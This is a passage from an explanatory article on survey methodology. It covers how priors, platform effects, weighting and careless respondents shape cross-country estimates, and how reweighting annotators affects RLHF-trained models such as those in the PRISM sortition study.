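Suppose both priors are bell curves centred on zero, with standard deviations of *s* for the country difference and *t* for the platform difference. For simplicity, work in percentage points and assume samples so large that chance hardly matters. The model then estimates

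country difference = 13 × *s*² / (*s*² + *t*²)

| Prior for country (*s*) | Prior for platform (*t*) | Estimated country difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 10.4 | 1.6 to 19.2 |
| 10 | 10 | 6.5 | −7.4 to 20.4 |
| 5 | 10 | 2.6 | −6.2 to 11.4 |

The first researcher could report a clear difference between the countries, and the third could report that there was none. They used the same data, and a million more respondents from the same two sources wouldn't bring their results closer together. Nothing in the output shows that the results depend on the priors, since the intervals look like any others. A researcher can check by swapping the two priors and fitting the model again. If the shares of the difference attributed to country and platform swap too, they came from the priors.

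A third country covered by both platforms could link the datasets. Suppose 66% of that country's Prolific sample condemn the nurse, compared with 60% of its sample from the company that runs the Kenyan panel. Canada is then 5 points above the third country on Prolific, and Kenya is 2 points below it on the other platform. The gap between Canada and Kenya is therefore 7 points, and the gap between the platforms is 6.

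This works only if the platform gap of 6 points is the same everywhere. In the crossed study by Boas and colleagues, the gap between Mechanical Turk and Qualtrics on the hidden instruction was 53 points in the United States and 42 in India. Assuming the same gap for both countries would have introduced an error of 11 points, nearly as large as the difference between Canada and Kenya.

### Bounds on what remains

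When no adjustment can separate the platform from the population, a researcher can still ask how large the platform effect would have to be to change the conclusion. If the platform gap could be anything up to *m* points in either direction, then

recorded gap − *m* ≤ country gap ≤ recorded gap + *m*

Suppose researchers have seen platform gaps of up to 9 points on comparable items, such as the gap between the two AIMS samples in support for a ban on sentient AI. With 500 respondents per country, chance adds a margin of about 6 points at each end:

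| Recorded gap | Country gap, allowing for the platform | Allowing for chance as well |
|---|---|---|
| 6 points | −3 to 15 | −9 to 21 |
| 13 points | 4 to 22 | −2 to 28 |
| 20 points | 11 to 29 | 5 to 35 |

If the platform gap is 9 points, the platforms alone could have produced a 6-point difference between countries, so it doesn't show which country is stricter. A 20-point difference is large enough to show that, but the researcher should report it as "probably between 11 and 29 points, before sampling error", not as 20. The 13-point difference in the nurse example exceeds the platform gap by only 4 points, which is too little to establish a real difference once sampling error is included.

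The result depends heavily on the choice of *m*, and the largest gap among a few comparisons is probably smaller than the largest possible one. What counts as "comparable" is also debatable. The two AIMS samples differed by 35 points on whether people had ever had a conversation with an AI, and that gap may be a poor guide to moral questions but a good one for questions about chatbots. The bounds also don't cover errors that both platforms share, such as recruiting too many graduates in Kenya.

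#### Bounds for weights and careless answers

After weighting, a similar analysis can show how much an unmeasured trait might matter:

bias = *ρ* × √[variance of answers × variance of weights × *R*² / (1 − *R*²)]

Here *R*² is the share of the variation in the ideal weights that the missing trait accounts for, and *ρ* is the correlation between the resulting errors in the weights and people's answers. Researchers can't observe either figure, but they can compare the missing trait with one they measured. In a worked polling example, *Sensitivity analysis for survey weights* shows that leaving out a trait as influential as education would bias the estimate by about 2.5 points. For the nurse question, attitudes to privacy very likely matter more than education does.

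Researchers can also calculate bounds instead of assuming that careless respondents click at random. If 58% of Kenyan respondents condemn the nurse and 20% of respondents are careless, the share among careful respondents is 47.5% if every careless respondent condemned the nurse and 72.5% if none did. This range includes the Canadian figure of 71%. Tyler, Grimmer and Westwood (2024), in *A Statistical Framework to Engage the Problem of Disengaged Survey Respondents*, note that there is no consensus on how to use attention checks, so a single corrected figure would often suggest more certainty than there is.

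### Reweighting the people who train a model

Whether annotators should match a population depends on what their judgments are for. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes three purposes. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, they don't need to resemble the public. If they supply evidence the designers lack, their backgrounds matter when background affects what they know. If they have authority to decide how a model should behave, representing the public is a matter of fairness. Census weights make most sense for this last purpose.

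Eckman and colleagues tested weighting in a simulation. They imagined a population in which half the people were more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, and trained a classifier on labels from a pool that underrepresented the first half. They then duplicated that group's labels until both groups were equally represented. This made the classifier's predicted probabilities about as accurate as those of one trained on a representative pool, but hardly changed its yes-or-no decisions. Duplicating labels didn't reliably help with hate speech, which was much rarer.

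Weighting by population isn't always best. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographic Pluralism*, had language models simulate the opinions of different groups, then combined them to predict a country's opinions. Counting every group equally gave better predictions overall than weighting by population, partly because the simulations tended to be worse for larger groups. A preference dataset could have the same problem if its largest group also gave the least trustworthy answers.

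Annotators' backgrounds affect the models trained on their ratings. Ali and colleagues trained models on ratings from contrasting groups of real annotators and compared them on toxicity or emotional awareness. Models trained on liberal and conservative raters differed by 5.0 points, those trained on white and Black raters by 4.7, and those trained on women and men by 3.4. Weighting should have a smaller effect because it usually changes the mix of raters only partly, while these comparisons replace one group entirely with another.

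How the ratings were combined mattered more. Keeping every individual rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than using majority verdicts. A dataset that contains only majority verdicts also can't be reweighted later. Xu and colleagues point to HelpSteer2, a preference dataset that at first included only the average of five annotators' scores and later added the individual scores.

#### PRISM with American weights

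Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) ran the most direct test so far in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*. They set American targets for seven traits, including religion, education and age. From 1,394 PRISM participants, they drew panels of 145 that met these targets, using a lottery like those used to choose citizens' assemblies. They trained one version of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on a single panel and another on all 1,394 participants, with each person weighted by their chance of selection.

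The team evaluated the models using 75 principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped write. GPT-5.2 generated 3,000 questions from these principles and ranked the models' answers. The weighted model beat the unweighted one in 52.0% of comparisons, and the model trained on the panel beat the unweighted one in 61.8%. Training on the panel changed the model's behaviour, but weighting changed it very little.

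Even the 2-point advantage may not come entirely from demographic weighting. The weighted version also counted every participant equally before applying the weights, while in the unweighted version participants who made more comparisons counted for more. The design can't separate the effects of these two changes.

Better demographic balance can't explain why the panel did so much better than the weights. Sana and colleagues prove that, averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw, training on a panel has the same objective as weighting everyone. The team drew only one panel for the main experiment, so luck may have played a part. The panel's model was also trained on each comparison about ten times as often, because its dataset was a tenth of the size and training was equally long, but shorter training didn't change the ranking.

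Only 56 of the panel's 145 members took part from the United States, but the panel's model beat one trained on PRISM's representative American sample in 57.6% of comparisons. This result would be strange if the test measured agreement with American values. GPT-5.2's bias toward certain answers may also have influenced it.

PRISM and the study by Ali and colleagues drew all their participants from Prolific, so neither could test whether weighting removes a platform effect. A researcher could test this by asking for the same preferences on two platforms, weighting both samples to the same census, and checking whether weighting made the two trained models more alike.
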